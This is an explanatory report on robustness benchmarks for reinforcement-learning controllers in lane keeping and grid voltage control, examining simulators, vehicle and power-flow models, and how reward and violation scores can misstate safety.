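# Robustness benchmarks for learned controllers in vehicle lane keeping and grid voltage control, and what they measure about safety

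## What are lane keeping and voltage control, and why train a controller for them?

Lane keeping means steering a vehicle so that it stays between the lines of its lane. Voltage control means holding the voltages in an electricity grid within set limits while supply and demand change. A controller repeatedly uses measurements to choose a steering angle for the car or a device setting for the grid. Engineers have designed such controllers by hand for decades. Researchers now also train neural networks for both tasks by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, and then attack the trained networks in simulation to find out how they fail. Robustness benchmarks are tests that measure those failures.

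### Steering a car along its lane

A car needs constant small corrections to follow a lane, because roads curve, crosswinds push the car and tyres slip. Two measurements describe how far off course it is. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) defines the cross-track error as the sideways distance from the centre of the vehicle to the centre line of the lane. The heading error is the angle between the direction in which the car points and the direction of the lane. Both are needed because a car exactly on the centre line will still leave the lane within seconds if it points the wrong way.

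The simplest common controller is PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative. With e for the error, it computes

steering angle = K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

so that the correction depends on the present error, on the error that has built up over time and on how fast the error is changing. An engineer has to choose the three constants, usually by testing. A geometric alternative, pure pursuit, picks a point on the lane some distance ahead and steers along the arc that leads to it. Shaju, Southward and Ahmadian (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller*, trace its first use on a vehicle to Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. They note that it tracks tight corners poorly, and that a badly chosen distance can make the steering oscillate.

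Model predictive control (MPC), a more elaborate method, uses a mathematical model of the car to calculate the best series of steering commands for a short period ahead, within limits such as the maximum steering angle. It applies only the first command, then repeats the calculation at the next time step.

Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration*, give the usual reasons for replacing MPC and PID controllers with a neural network. MPC is tedious to tune, and its performance depends on its model of the car. A simple model misses some of the car's behaviour, while a detailed one may take too long to compute during driving. PID tuning relies on experience and does not adapt. Slippery roads make the car even harder to model, so Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced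 Challenges*, used reinforcement learning for lane keeping in snow.

In simulation, Wu and colleagues' learned controller outperformed their combined MPC and PID controller, especially when the latter had incomplete information about the vehicle. But the learned controller was trained with the MPC and PID controller as its teacher, and both received the exact position of the lane, which no real camera provides.

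### Holding a network's voltage

A local electricity network carries power from a substation along lines to homes and businesses. Voltage drops along a line as current flows through it, so when households draw a lot of power in the evening, the voltage at the far end falls. Around noon, solar panels push power back into the line and raise the voltage near them. Engineers measure or calculate voltage at points called buses and express it in per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of the nominal value. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, give the typical permitted band as 5% either side of nominal, or 0.95 to 1.05 p.u.

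Three kinds of equipment do most of the conventional work:

- A tap changer alters the winding ratio of a transformer, which raises or lowers the voltage of everything downstream in small steps.
- A capacitor bank, which an operator or a timer switches on or off, supplies reactive power. This is power that flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work, and supplying it locally lifts the voltage.
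- An inverter, the electronic device that connects solar panels or a battery to the network, can supply or absorb reactive power in any amount up to its rating.

Many inverters follow a droop curve, a fixed rule under which the inverter absorbs more reactive power as its own voltage rises and supplies more as it falls. The rule needs no communication, but its slope must be chosen to keep control stable and effective. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) describes a method for computing such slopes. Its test case is part of a real network in Vermont, with 1,072 nodes, 209 homes and 30 solar sites, where a tap-changing regulator holds the voltage at the head of the line.

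A droop curve responds only to the voltage at its own inverter. An operator can coordinate all the devices by computing the best settings for the whole network at once, but this approach draws objections similar to those against MPC. Akter and Nazaripouya argue that the calculation requires complete and accurate knowledge of the network's layout, equipment and operating conditions. Real networks change layout often and have few meters, and computing time rises steeply with network size. Akmal (2026) also objects to the heavy computation and dependence on accurate grid models in model-based coordination of capacitors and inverters.

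A trained controller avoids the repeated calculation because it turns measurements into settings in a single pass. It still depends on a model, but much of the modelling work moves from operation into training. Akter and Nazaripouya, for example, train their controller on a simulated 13-node network, and someone has to supply the simulator with that network's layout and loads.

### Learning by trial and error

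Reinforcement learning repeats one cycle. Take a car that has drifted 30 centimetres to the left of the lane centre:

1. **Measure.** The controller receives the cross-track error, the heading error and the speed.
2. **Act.** It outputs a steering angle, say one degree to the right.
3. **Receive a reward.** The car moves, and the simulator returns a number that is higher the closer the car has stayed to the centre and the further it has travelled.
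4. **Repeat** from the new position.

Wu and colleagues ran this cycle every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, so ten seconds of driving contain 200 steps. One such run is called an episode. Over thousands of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely. Researchers call the resulting rule a policy, but this report uses the word "controller".

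A Markov decision process describes this cycle mathematically. It consists of the possible states of the system, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A car's position alone doesn't satisfy this assumption, because two cars at the same spot may be heading in different directions. Position, heading and speed together come much closer to satisfying it.

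*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes the state, which is the actual situation, from the observation, which is the data the sensors provide. The controller acts on the observation, so anyone who can falsify it can influence the steering.

### A limit on the average

A reward can combine comfort, speed, energy use and safety in one number, so it is a poor measure of safety alone. One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty each time the controller breaches a limit, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Akter and Nazaripouya point out that the controller still breaches limits if the penalty is small and becomes overcautious if it is very large.

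The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. Besides the reward r, each step produces a safety cost c, for example 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the controller that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where t counts the steps, E means the average over many episodes and d is the largest average cost that the designer will accept. A common way to solve the problem is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and let the training adjust λ. The weight goes up while the average cost exceeds d and comes down when the cost is below it.

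The E in the constraint means that the limit, d, applies to the average cost over episodes. Suppose d is 1 and later steps count in full. A controller that touches the line for one step in every episode meets the limit. So does one that drives perfectly in 99 episodes and spends 100 steps, or five seconds, off the road in the hundredth, because its average cost is the same. *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a preprint that covers both lane keeping and voltage control, limits the cost under the worst permitted attack, but that cost is still an average over episodes, and the training method offers no absolute guarantee.

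A trained controller also does not always meet the average limits it was given. Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, trained lane-keeping controllers for a small robot car to stay within an average of 5 centimetres from the lane centre and 0.02 collisions per episode. In simulated tests, the version that chose from a fixed set of steering commands missed both limits, averaging 6.6 centimetres and 0.17 collisions. The version with continuous steering met the first limit, at 3.1 centimetres, but missed the second, at 0.05 collisions. Both deviated less and collided less often than controllers trained with a fixed reward, which averaged about 10 centimetres and more than 0.3 collisions.

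### What a benchmark contains, and why it runs in simulation

A benchmark is a fixed test that different teams can use to compare their methods. A benchmark for controller robustness needs a task, data to run it on, an attacker with stated powers, one or more scores, and baselines, which are existing controllers to beat. Neither lane keeping nor voltage control has a standard benchmark, so two papers that report the same score may have run quite different tests.

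*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more complete recent examples for power systems. In one of its five tasks, the controller adjusts six flexible loads on a 33-bus network every half hour over a day, using real Australian demand data. The reward reflects the energy lost in the lines, and the safety cost records breaches of the voltage limits. *PowerZooJax* uses stress tests where a robustness benchmark would use an attacker. In other tasks, these tests include higher demand and lower line ratings.

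Another of the five tasks, scheduling 54 generators, shows why a benchmark needs more than one score. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the operating cost to £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a rule that starts the cheapest generators first, but it overloaded lines at a rate of 36%. A constrained version cut the overload rate to 6% but raised the cost to £3.50 million a day. Ranking these learned controllers by cost alone would have put the most dangerous one first. Pan and colleagues caution that a strong result on their benchmark does not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

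Training starts in simulation because an untrained network acts more or less at random. Wu and colleagues sent their simulated car back to the start whenever it strayed more than 1.5 metres from its path; on a real road, each of those resets could have been a crash. Simulation is also faster than real operation. Pan and colleagues trained the controller for the flexible loads on three million half-hour steps, about 170 years of grid operation, which they simulated in 32 seconds. Simulators can also produce events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, including deliberate attacks. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a motorway.

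### Why researchers study the two together

Lane keeping and voltage control involve very different physical systems but pose similar control problems. In both, every action changes the next measurement, so one bad action can lead to another. Both have a limit that a simulator can check as a number, the edge of the lane or a voltage of 1.05 p.u. Both controllers also depend on sensors that an attacker might falsify, such as a camera or a voltage meter. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes learned voltage controllers as highly vulnerable to cyberattacks and measurement errors, and researchers have the same worry about learned steering.

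The two tasks differ in how often the controller acts and how much harm a violation can do. A steering controller may act twenty times a second, while the grid controller in the 33-bus task acts every half hour. One step outside the lane can cause a collision, whereas a bus at 1.051 p.u. for one step may do no harm, so equal violation counts on the two tasks do not mean equal danger.

### Commercial use in 2025 and 2026

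Waymo trains its commercial driving software partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories the software proposes, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Because those cars have several kinds of sensor and their own safety checks, their record is little evidence about how a neural network would perform if it steered between lane lines on its own.

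The company comma also ships a learned driving policy in its driver-assistance software, openpilot. According to the 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma trained that policy inside a neural-network simulator. But the policy learned to predict the actions the simulator supplied, which is closer to imitation than to trial and error for a reward.

Power grids are further behind in using learned controllers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports that reinforcement-learning controllers see limited use in real power systems, mainly because maximising an average reward does not reliably prevent catastrophic actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) also attributes this to the large amount of training experience the method needs and its difficulty performing well in rare emergencies.

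Other kinds of machine learning are already in use. The Japanese grid company Chubu Electric Power Grid has used an AI system for voltage control in the Nagano region since May 2023. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, report that the company first calculated the best device settings for a year of past grid data and then trained the system on those settings. Human operators control the voltage with the system's help.

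## How does a lane-keeping simulator score a controller?

A lane-keeping simulator computes where the car goes after each steering command, then turns the car's position into a score. The designers' choices in both steps can make the same controller look safe or dangerous.

### One time step

The simplest simulators describe the car only by its lateral offset y (the cross-track error), its heading error ψ and its speed v. Once the controller has chosen a steering angle δ, the simulator applies the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. With left as positive, the model is

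dy/dt = v · sin ψ

dψ/dt = v · tan δ / L − v · κ

where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, and κ is the curvature of the road, or 1 divided by the radius of the bend. The second equation is an approximation that works near the lane centre. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres has to steer about 1.5 degrees just to keep its heading error at zero.

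A car is travelling at 10 m/s on a straight road, 0.30 metres left of centre and pointing 0.02 radians (about one degree) to the left. The controller steers 0.02 radians to the right. Over a step of 0.05 seconds, the offset grows by 10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 metres, to 0.31, while the heading error shrinks from 0.02 to about 0.016 radians. The car has moved further from the centre even though the controller steered correctly. Because steering changes the heading before it changes the offset, training has to count later rewards as well as the next one.

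Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, use a version that follows the car's centre of mass. It needs only two measurements, the distances from the centre of mass to each axle, so engineers can easily move a controller from one car to another.

### The same steering error at two speeds

If the steering angle is wrong by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and nothing corrects it, the car drives along a circle with a radius of L / tan δ, about 27 metres. Its lateral acceleration is v² · tan δ / L, or 3.7 m/s² at 10 m/s. The drift after t seconds is roughly half the acceleration times t², so the car drifts 1.5 metres, the distance at which Wu and colleagues reset their simulated car, in about 0.9 seconds, or 18 steps.

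At 25 m/s (90 km/h) the same formula gives 23 m/s², because it squares the speed. This is more than twice the acceleration of gravity, g, while ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can supply roughly 1 g. A real car would slide or run wide, but the simulated car follows a circle of 27-metre radius and is 1.5 metres off course in 0.36 seconds.

Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, cite an earlier result that the kinematic bicycle model is valid only while lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road. On a dry road with μ close to 1, the limit is about 4.9 m/s². A steering angle of 0.1 radians exceeds it at about 41 km/h. At 25 m/s, the largest steering angle within the limit is 1.2 degrees. If a benchmark runs this model at motorway speed and lets an attacker shift the steering by several degrees, its results don't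 describe how a real car would behave. On snow, with μ at 0.3, the limit drops to about 1.5 m/s², and even the 10 m/s example exceeds it.

A car can also stay within the limit and still move very differently from the model. Kong and colleagues had a real Hyundai Azera follow a wavy path under a model predictive controller that used the kinematic bicycle model. The car's average distance from the path was 0.41 metres at 10 m/s and 1.08 metres at 15 m/s. The path swung 4 metres to each side every 100 metres, so the required lateral acceleration peaked at about 1.6 m/s² in the slower run and 3.6 m/s² in the faster one, both below the limit of 4.9 m/s². The car understeered, taking every bend wider than the model predicted. Sensor noise and the controller's short planning horizon may account for some of the error.

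### What tyre models, friction and delay add

*Vehicle Models* (Alrifaee, 2026) lists four kinds of model for a car's sideways motion: a point mass, the kinematic bicycle, a bicycle with tyre forces, and a model with many connected bodies. Simulators that need more realism than the kinematic bicycle usually add tyre forces first.

A tyre produces sideways force by slipping a little, so that it points in a slightly different direction from the one in which it moves. The angle between the two directions is the slip angle, α. Bou Ghosn and colleagues compare three ways of turning it into a force:

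- The linear model sets the force to a constant times α. It works for small slip angles and overestimates the force for larger ones.
- The Dugoff model lets the force level off as slip grows, and needs few parameters.
- The Pacejka model, or "Magic Formula", is a curve fitted to measurements. It is the most accurate of the three but needs many parameters.

A simulator in which tyre force levels off can represent a car that keeps going straight with its wheels turned. The friction coefficient μ sets the maximum force, so the tyre reaches its limit sooner when μ is lower.

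Published limits for these models are hard to compare. Bou Ghosn and colleagues cite one study that restricts the bicycle model with linear tyres to accelerations below 0.4 g and another that restricts it to below 0.2 g. Both limits are stricter than the one for the cruder kinematic model on a dry road, presumably because different researchers tolerated different amounts of error.

Kong and colleagues compared the two bicycle models using recordings from a winding test track, driven at an average of 13.8 m/s. They started each model from a measured state and let it predict the car's position. After 0.2 seconds both were wrong by 7 or 8 centimetres. After 0.8 seconds the kinematic model was wrong by 40 centimetres and the tyre-based one by 27. The kinematic model's error fell to 33 centimetres when they calculated in steps of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, because the longer steps make each turn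 wider, as understeer does. Two simulators with the same equations can therefore move the car differently if their time steps differ.

Real steering also takes time to move. Kong and colleagues limited their controller to a change of 10 degrees per second. At that rate, a 5.7-degree error takes 0.57 seconds to build up, and the car in the 10 m/s example takes about 1.2 seconds to drift 1.5 metres instead of 0.9 seconds. But the limit slows the correction just as much. A pure delay between measuring and steering is a separate problem. At 25 m/s, a 0.2-second delay means the car travels 5 metres before its wheels respond. Orosz, Voros and Takacs (2025) add steering dynamics to a bicycle model but leave out delays in the control loop to limit their scope. A simulator that leaves out both effects favours controllers that make very fast corrections. It also lets an attacker flip the steering back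 and forth in ways a real steering motor would smooth out.

### From position to reward

highway-env is a free collection of small driving tasks maintained by the Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation for reinforcement-learning software. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.racetrack_env* contains a typical lane-keeping reward. At each step, the controller earns

1 / (1 + 4y²)

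The simulator scores the car's position in the lane as 1 at the centre, 0.72 at an offset of 0.31 metres and 0.2 at one metre. It subtracts up to 0.3 for the size of the steering command and 1 for a crash, then rescales the result from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The resulting reward is set to zero if the car is off the road. An episode ends when the car crashes or leaves the road, or after 300 seconds.

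At the edge of its 5-metre lane, a car earns 0.04 by the formula but 0.52 after rescaling. Without the steering penalty, a car that drives along the edge for the whole episode therefore earns 52% of a perfect score, while one that drives perfectly for 150 seconds and then leaves the road earns 50%. If an attack halves the reward, a reader cannot tell from the total alone which of these happened.

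A reward with more terms can make poor lane keeping harder to detect. Hosseini Miangoleh, Jalal Aghdasian and Abdollahi (2025), in *BLIP-FusePPO*, trained a lane-keeping controller in Webots, a general-purpose robot simulator. Their reward combines lane position, speed and distance to obstacles, and they clip the total to between −1 and 1. With their published weights, the bonus for having the nearest obstacle 8 to 10 metres away is worth 1.5 on its own. A car at that distance and at the target speed earns about 1.0 whether it is in the lane centre or 1.79 metres off centre, just short of the 1.8 metres at which the episode ends.

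### Tracking error and departures

Because rewards differ so much between papers, researchers often also report the root mean square error (RMSE) of the offset:

RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ yᵢ² )

where N is the number of time steps. It has a physical unit, metres, and squaring gives large offsets extra weight. Over 100 test drives, Hosseini Miangoleh and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.110 metres for their controller, against 0.242 and 0.198 for two earlier methods. The standard deviation they report is exactly half the RMSE for all three controllers, a regularity they do not explain. Their results also give no number of lane departures.

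That omission matters because RMSE is an average over time. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it drives for 100 seconds at a constant offset of 0.20 metres, its RMSE is 0.20 metres and it never touches a line. Its RMSE is also 0.20 metres if it drives in the exact centre for all but 2.5 of those seconds, which it spends 1.26 metres off centre and partly in the next lane. Ending an episode when the car leaves the road can hide even more, because no later errors enter the average.

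A departure count would distinguish the two drives, but the count depends on how a departure is defined. This car departs at an offset of 0.85 metres if a departure means that a wheel crosses the line, and at 1.75 metres if it means that the car's centre does. In the 10 m/s example, the car takes about 0.3 seconds to move from the first offset to the second. A controller that recovers in that time has one departure under the first definition and none under the second.

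### What the simulators represent

The simulators in common use range from a few equations to a virtual town. Duckietown is a teaching and research platform with small camera-guided robots and a matching simulator. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine, with rendered streets, weather and sensors. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of safety tests, also called SafeBench, that runs on CARLA.

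| Simulator or task | Controller's inputs | Physics | Usual score | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state-only models | Offset, heading error, speed | Kinematic or tyre-based bicycle | Total reward, RMSE, steps outside the lane | Camera, traffic, often steering delay |
| highway-env: lane keeping | State of the car and its target, with added noise | Bicycle with friction | Reward for staying centred | Camera, traffic, a departure limit in the default settings |
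| highway-env: racetrack | Map of the surroundings in 3-metre squares | Kinematic bicycle | Centring reward until the car crashes or leaves the road | Camera, tyre forces, high speed |
| highway-env: highway | Positions and speeds of nearby cars | Kinematic bicycle | Speed, use of the right-hand lane, no collisions | Camera, tyre forces, any reward for centring |
| Duckietown | Camera image | Small robot that turns by driving its two wheels at different speeds | Distance, deviation from lane centre, collisions | The weight, tyres and speed of a full-size car |
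| Webots, as in *BLIP-FusePPO* | Camera, laser distance scanner, output of a PID controller, text description of the scene | Rigid-body physics, target speed 20 km/h | RMSE | Published tyre settings, motorway speed |
| CARLA with SafeBench | Four numbers, optionally with directions, an overhead map or a camera image | Game-engine car with four wheels and tyre friction | Ten measures and a weighted total | A separate test of lane keeping alone |

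The controller's inputs matter as much as the physics. A simulator that supplies only the vehicle's state leaves out worn lines, glare and lane-detection errors. The highway-env lane-keeping task adds a little random noise to the controller's numerical inputs, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lane Keeping*, but this is a much milder error than mistaking a tar seam for a lane line in a camera image.

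Camera-based simulators include lane detection, but its errors can affect the score. Hosseini Miangoleh and colleagues detect the lane lines in the camera image, measure the offset in pixels and convert it to metres. If the detection is wrong, so are the reward and the RMSE, even though the simulator has the car's true position. In a test of attacks on the camera, this method could score a car as centred while it is leaving the road.

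The Duckietown robot has no steered front wheels, so the bicycle model does not describe it. It is useful because researchers can run the same camera-based controller in simulation and on an inexpensive physical robot. When Gao and colleagues tightened the permitted average deviation from 7.5 to 5 centimetres, their simulated robot turned more often and stayed closer to the centre, but covered less distance. In a separate study described by Duckietown, researchers attacked the training of camera-based controllers, but only in simulation.

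### Keeping a lane is not the same as driving in traffic

In a pure lane-keeping task, the controller steers, the road is empty and the score depends on the car's offset from the lane center. highway-env's best-known task, highway-v0, differs on all three points. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* describes a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles. Before rescaling, the default reward gives up to 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for driving in the rightmost lane, and subtracts 1 for a collision. Leaving the road does not end the episode.

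In the default version, the learned controller chooses once a second whether to change to the left or right lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. A built-in, hand-designed controller steers the car and holds the chosen lane, as the Farama Foundation's *Actions* explains. If an attacker falsifies the measurements the learned controller receives, the car may change lane at a bad moment, but the built-in controller still follows the lane.

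If users switch to direct steering, the simulated car can make turns that no tyre could hold. Cars start at 23 to 25 m/s and can reach 40 m/s, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*. The default kinematic bicycle model allows steering angles of up to 45 degrees. An optional setting adds friction.

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) used highway-v0 as the driving task in a robustness benchmark and found that, without a defence, attacks lowered the total reward by about 3% at most. They accurately describe it as a decision-making task. Its standard reward does not measure lane position, so the result is not evidence that a learned steering controller would stay in its lane under attack. One of their three training methods uses continuous commands and so may have steered directly, but a car that wandered across the lane without hitting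 anything could still have kept its reward.

MetaDrive, another driving simulator, also treats lane keeping and dealing with other cars as separate skills. According to a comment in its reward code, shown in *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a car trained without a reward term for lane position can learn to overtake but fail to keep its lane. Conversely, a controller trained on an empty road has never had to react to another car.

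SafeBench measures both in traffic. Xu and colleagues built it from eight kinds of situation that often precede crashes, such as a vehicle running a red light, and kept the 2,352 test cases in which at least two of four trained controllers crashed. This selection partly explains the high collision rates, which do not estimate how often such controllers would crash in ordinary traffic. Among the ten measures, they class distance driven off the road as safety, but group crossing into another lane with harsh acceleration and abrupt turning as "etiquette".

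That classification affects which controller looks best. The one trained with a method called PPO drove the least distance off the road, about one twenty-fifth as far as the next best, and had the lowest collision rate, 60%. But it crossed into other lanes an average of 3.5 times per test, compared with about 2.5 for two of its rivals. It ranked first on the weighted total, with 0.606 out of 1, but would have ranked third of four on lane keeping alone.

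## How does a voltage-control simulator score a controller?

A voltage-control simulator calculates the voltages afresh at every step from the power entering and leaving the network at each bus, whereas a lane-keeping simulator moves the car on from its last position. The designers of a voltage-control simulator then have to turn dozens or thousands of voltages into a score.

### One time step

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, introduced a simulator called MAPDN, in which solar inverters control the voltage of a local network. One step runs roughly as follows:

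1. The simulator reads the next values from files of past electricity demand and solar output.
2. The controller receives measurements, such as demand, solar output and bus voltages, and sets its devices.
3. A power-flow solver computes the voltage at every bus.
4. The simulator computes the reward from those voltages and records any that are out of range.

It then moves on to the next values in the files, three minutes later.

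The files fix demand and sunshine in advance, so the controller can't change them. Some devices carry the effects of one step into the next, such as a battery that is empty at noon and can't supply power until it recharges. Inverter settings don't carry over in this way. If the controller sets an inverter wrongly at noon and correctly at 12:03, the voltage at 12:03 is the same as if the mistake had never happened. In lane keeping, a steering mistake leaves the car in the wrong place at the start of the next step.

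### Active and reactive power

In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. When they swing together, power flows in one direction. This is active power, P, which runs motors and heats homes. When the current swings slightly earlier or later than the voltage, some power flows into the equipment and back out in every cycle. This is reactive power, Q, which adds to the current in the lines and changes the voltage.

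An inverter with rating S must keep P² + Q² at or below S², where P is its real power and Q is its reactive power. Wang and colleagues gave each inverter a rating 20% above the maximum output of its solar panels. In full sun, the inverter can supply or absorb reactive power up to √(1.2² − 1²) ≈ 0.66 times that output. At night, it can use its whole rating for reactive power. The inverter has the least reactive power available to correct the voltage at midday, when solar power raises the voltage most.

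### From power to voltage

A power-flow solver looks for the voltages at which the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it. Most local networks branch like a tree, so the solver can treat them line by line. Each line has a resistance R, which turns some of the power into heat, and a reactance X, which opposes changes in the current. If P and Q enter the line at bus i, the voltage at bus j at the other end satisfies

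V_j² = V_i² − 2(R·P + X·Q) + (R² + X²)(P² + Q²) / V_i²

*PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) gives this equation together with the balance of active and reactive power at each bus. The balance includes line losses, which depend on the voltages, so the solver must guess the voltages and repeat the calculation until they stop changing. Grids whose lines form loops need more general equations, which include timing differences between voltages at different buses.

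The last term is usually small. Without it, and with voltages close to 1 p.u., the equation reduces to

V ≈ V₀ + R·P + X·Q

where V₀ is the voltage at the start of the line, and P and Q are now the powers injected at the far end. Solar export counts as positive and demand as negative.

### A sensor error in a two-bus network

In a simple example, a substation holds its voltage at 1 p.u. and connects through a single line to a bus with solar panels. The line has R = 0.06 and X = 0.04, and P = 1 is the panels' full output. When the panels export their full output, the voltage at their bus is 1 + 0.06 × 1 = 1.06 p.u., above a limit of 1.05.

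The controller can make the inverter absorb reactive power. With Q = −0.5, the voltage is 1 + 0.06 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 1.04, which is within the limit. The full equation gives 1.056 without absorption and 1.036 with it, so the approximation slightly overstates the voltage.

This correction increases the current, which raises the share of exported power that the line loses as heat from 5.4% to 7.0%. Wang and colleagues point out that keeping voltages safe and minimising losses can conflict even in a two-bus network. Reactive power also has a weak effect on voltage on lines where R is larger than X. Cancelling the rise completely would take Q = −1.5, more than twice what the inverter can supply in full sun.

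Suppose the voltage sensor reads 0.05 too low. The true voltage is 1.06, but the controller receives 1.01 and leaves the inverter alone, so the breach continues. The simulator still has the true voltage and can record the breach. If its designers computed the score from the sensor reading, the same run would count as safe.

### The size of a breach or the number of breaches

PowerGym offers four test networks, with 13 to about 8,500 buses. Once an hour for a simulated day, the controller switches capacitors, sets voltage regulators to one of 33 tap positions, and charges or discharges batteries. It loses reward for voltage breaches, device use and line losses. The voltage penalty adds up how far each bus is outside the band from 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal voltage. A bus at 1.06 times nominal adds 0.01 to the penalty, while a bus at 1.049 adds nothing.

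The default weights for the 13-bus network can penalize correcting a breach more than leaving it in place. Moving a tap changer by one position carries a penalty of 1/33, or about 0.03, so correcting a single bus at 1.06 improves the total reward only if the breach would otherwise last more than three hours. If line losses rise by one percentage point of total power, the penalty is 0.1, the same as for ten buses at 1.06. An attack that makes the controller run one tap changer from end to end adds a penalty of 0.97, about the same as leaving all 13 buses at 1.06 for seven hours. A large fall in the PowerGym reward may therefore reflect equipment wear more than unsafe voltages.

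A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to control. Of the four networks, Fan and colleagues judged the 123-bus one the least prone to voltage breaches under normal demand and the 8,500-bus one the most prone. Users can make any of them harder to control by scaling up demand.

*A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (Gao and Yu, 2022) describes a similar simulator, built at the University of California, Riverside, with networks of 13, 123 and 8,500 buses. Volt-VAR control means controlling voltage through reactive power, which is measured in VAR. The controller sets tap changers and capacitors every half hour, and demand follows London smart-meter readings from 2011 to 2014. By default, the simulation isn't divided into episodes, because grid operation has no natural end.

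Users choose among four rewards. Two penalise every deviation from 1 p.u., and two penalise only the number of buses outside the 5% band. One reward in each pair also includes line losses. With the default weights, the deviation rewards subtract 0.02 for a bus at 1.04 p.u. and 0.03 for one at 1.06, so an attack that moves many buses slightly within the band can lower the score as much as one serious breach. The counting rewards subtract nothing for a bus at 1.04 and 0.5 for one at either 1.06 or 1.20, so a controller gains nothing by reducing a breach unless it brings the bus back within the band.

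In Gao and Yu's tests, learned controllers began to outscore the conventional control rules after about 500 steps, or ten days of half-hourly decisions. The tests used a deviation reward, so the result doesn't show that the learned controllers caused fewer breaches.

Their dataset also gives the controller different measurements from the two-bus example: power readings, device positions and the time, but no voltages. In one option, the customers' readings are a day old. A faulty voltage sensor would therefore not affect the controller, and an attacker would have to falsify the power readings instead. PowerGym does give the controller the bus voltages, so a study of false voltage readings can produce opposite results in the two simulators, even on the same 123-bus network.

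### Many controllers on one network

MAPDN treats every solar inverter as a separate learner. There are 6 on its 33-bus network, 22 on a 141-bus network and 38 on a 322-bus network. Inverters in the same region share their measurements, and all of them receive the same reward:

r = −(average voltage penalty over all buses) − 0.1 × (average reactive power used)

Wang and colleagues tried three forms of the voltage penalty: the absolute deviation from 1 p.u., the squared deviation, and a bowl-shaped curve that is nearly flat around 1 p.u. and steep outside the 5% band. On the 141-bus network, the common algorithm MADDPG kept every bus in range in 92% of time steps when trained with the absolute deviation, and in 69% when trained with the squared deviation. At the 1.05 limit, the squared penalty rises only a tenth as fast as the absolute one, so the controller gains less reward for using reactive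 power to make the last correction. A comparison of two algorithms is weak evidence about their robustness if their designers used different penalties.

MAPDN reports voltage violations separately from the reward, mainly through two measures. The controllable rate is the share of time steps in which every bus is within range, and the second measure is the share of all bus voltages that are out of range. The two can rank controllers differently. On the 141-bus network with the absolute penalty, the IPPO algorithm had a controllable rate of 77%, compared with 72% for IDDPG. But when violations occurred, they affected more buses on average under IPPO, so 13.8% of all voltages were out of range, compared with 9.7% under IDDPG.

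Even without an attacker, none of the learned controllers matched droop control, a fixed rule by which an inverter responds to its own voltage. On the two smaller networks, droop control kept the voltage at every bus in range in all the tests. On the 322-bus network, it did so in 99.4% of time steps, compared with 78% for the best learned controller. Any robustness test on MAPDN should include droop control as a baseline, because a learned controller that loses little performance under attack may still be worse than droop control.

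### Safety as a separate cost

PowerZooJax keeps the reward separate from the safety costs. In both the 33-bus task, which has six flexible loads, and the 141-bus task, the reward is the negative of the line losses, and one safety cost counts the buses outside a band of 0.94 to 1.06 p.u. in each half-hour step. In the 141-bus task, four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads each have their own controller. Each controller receives the voltage at its own bus and at four nearby buses, plus the minimum, maximum and average voltage across the network. This task also has safety costs for overloaded lines and for device limits, including one for solar power that the controllers waste.

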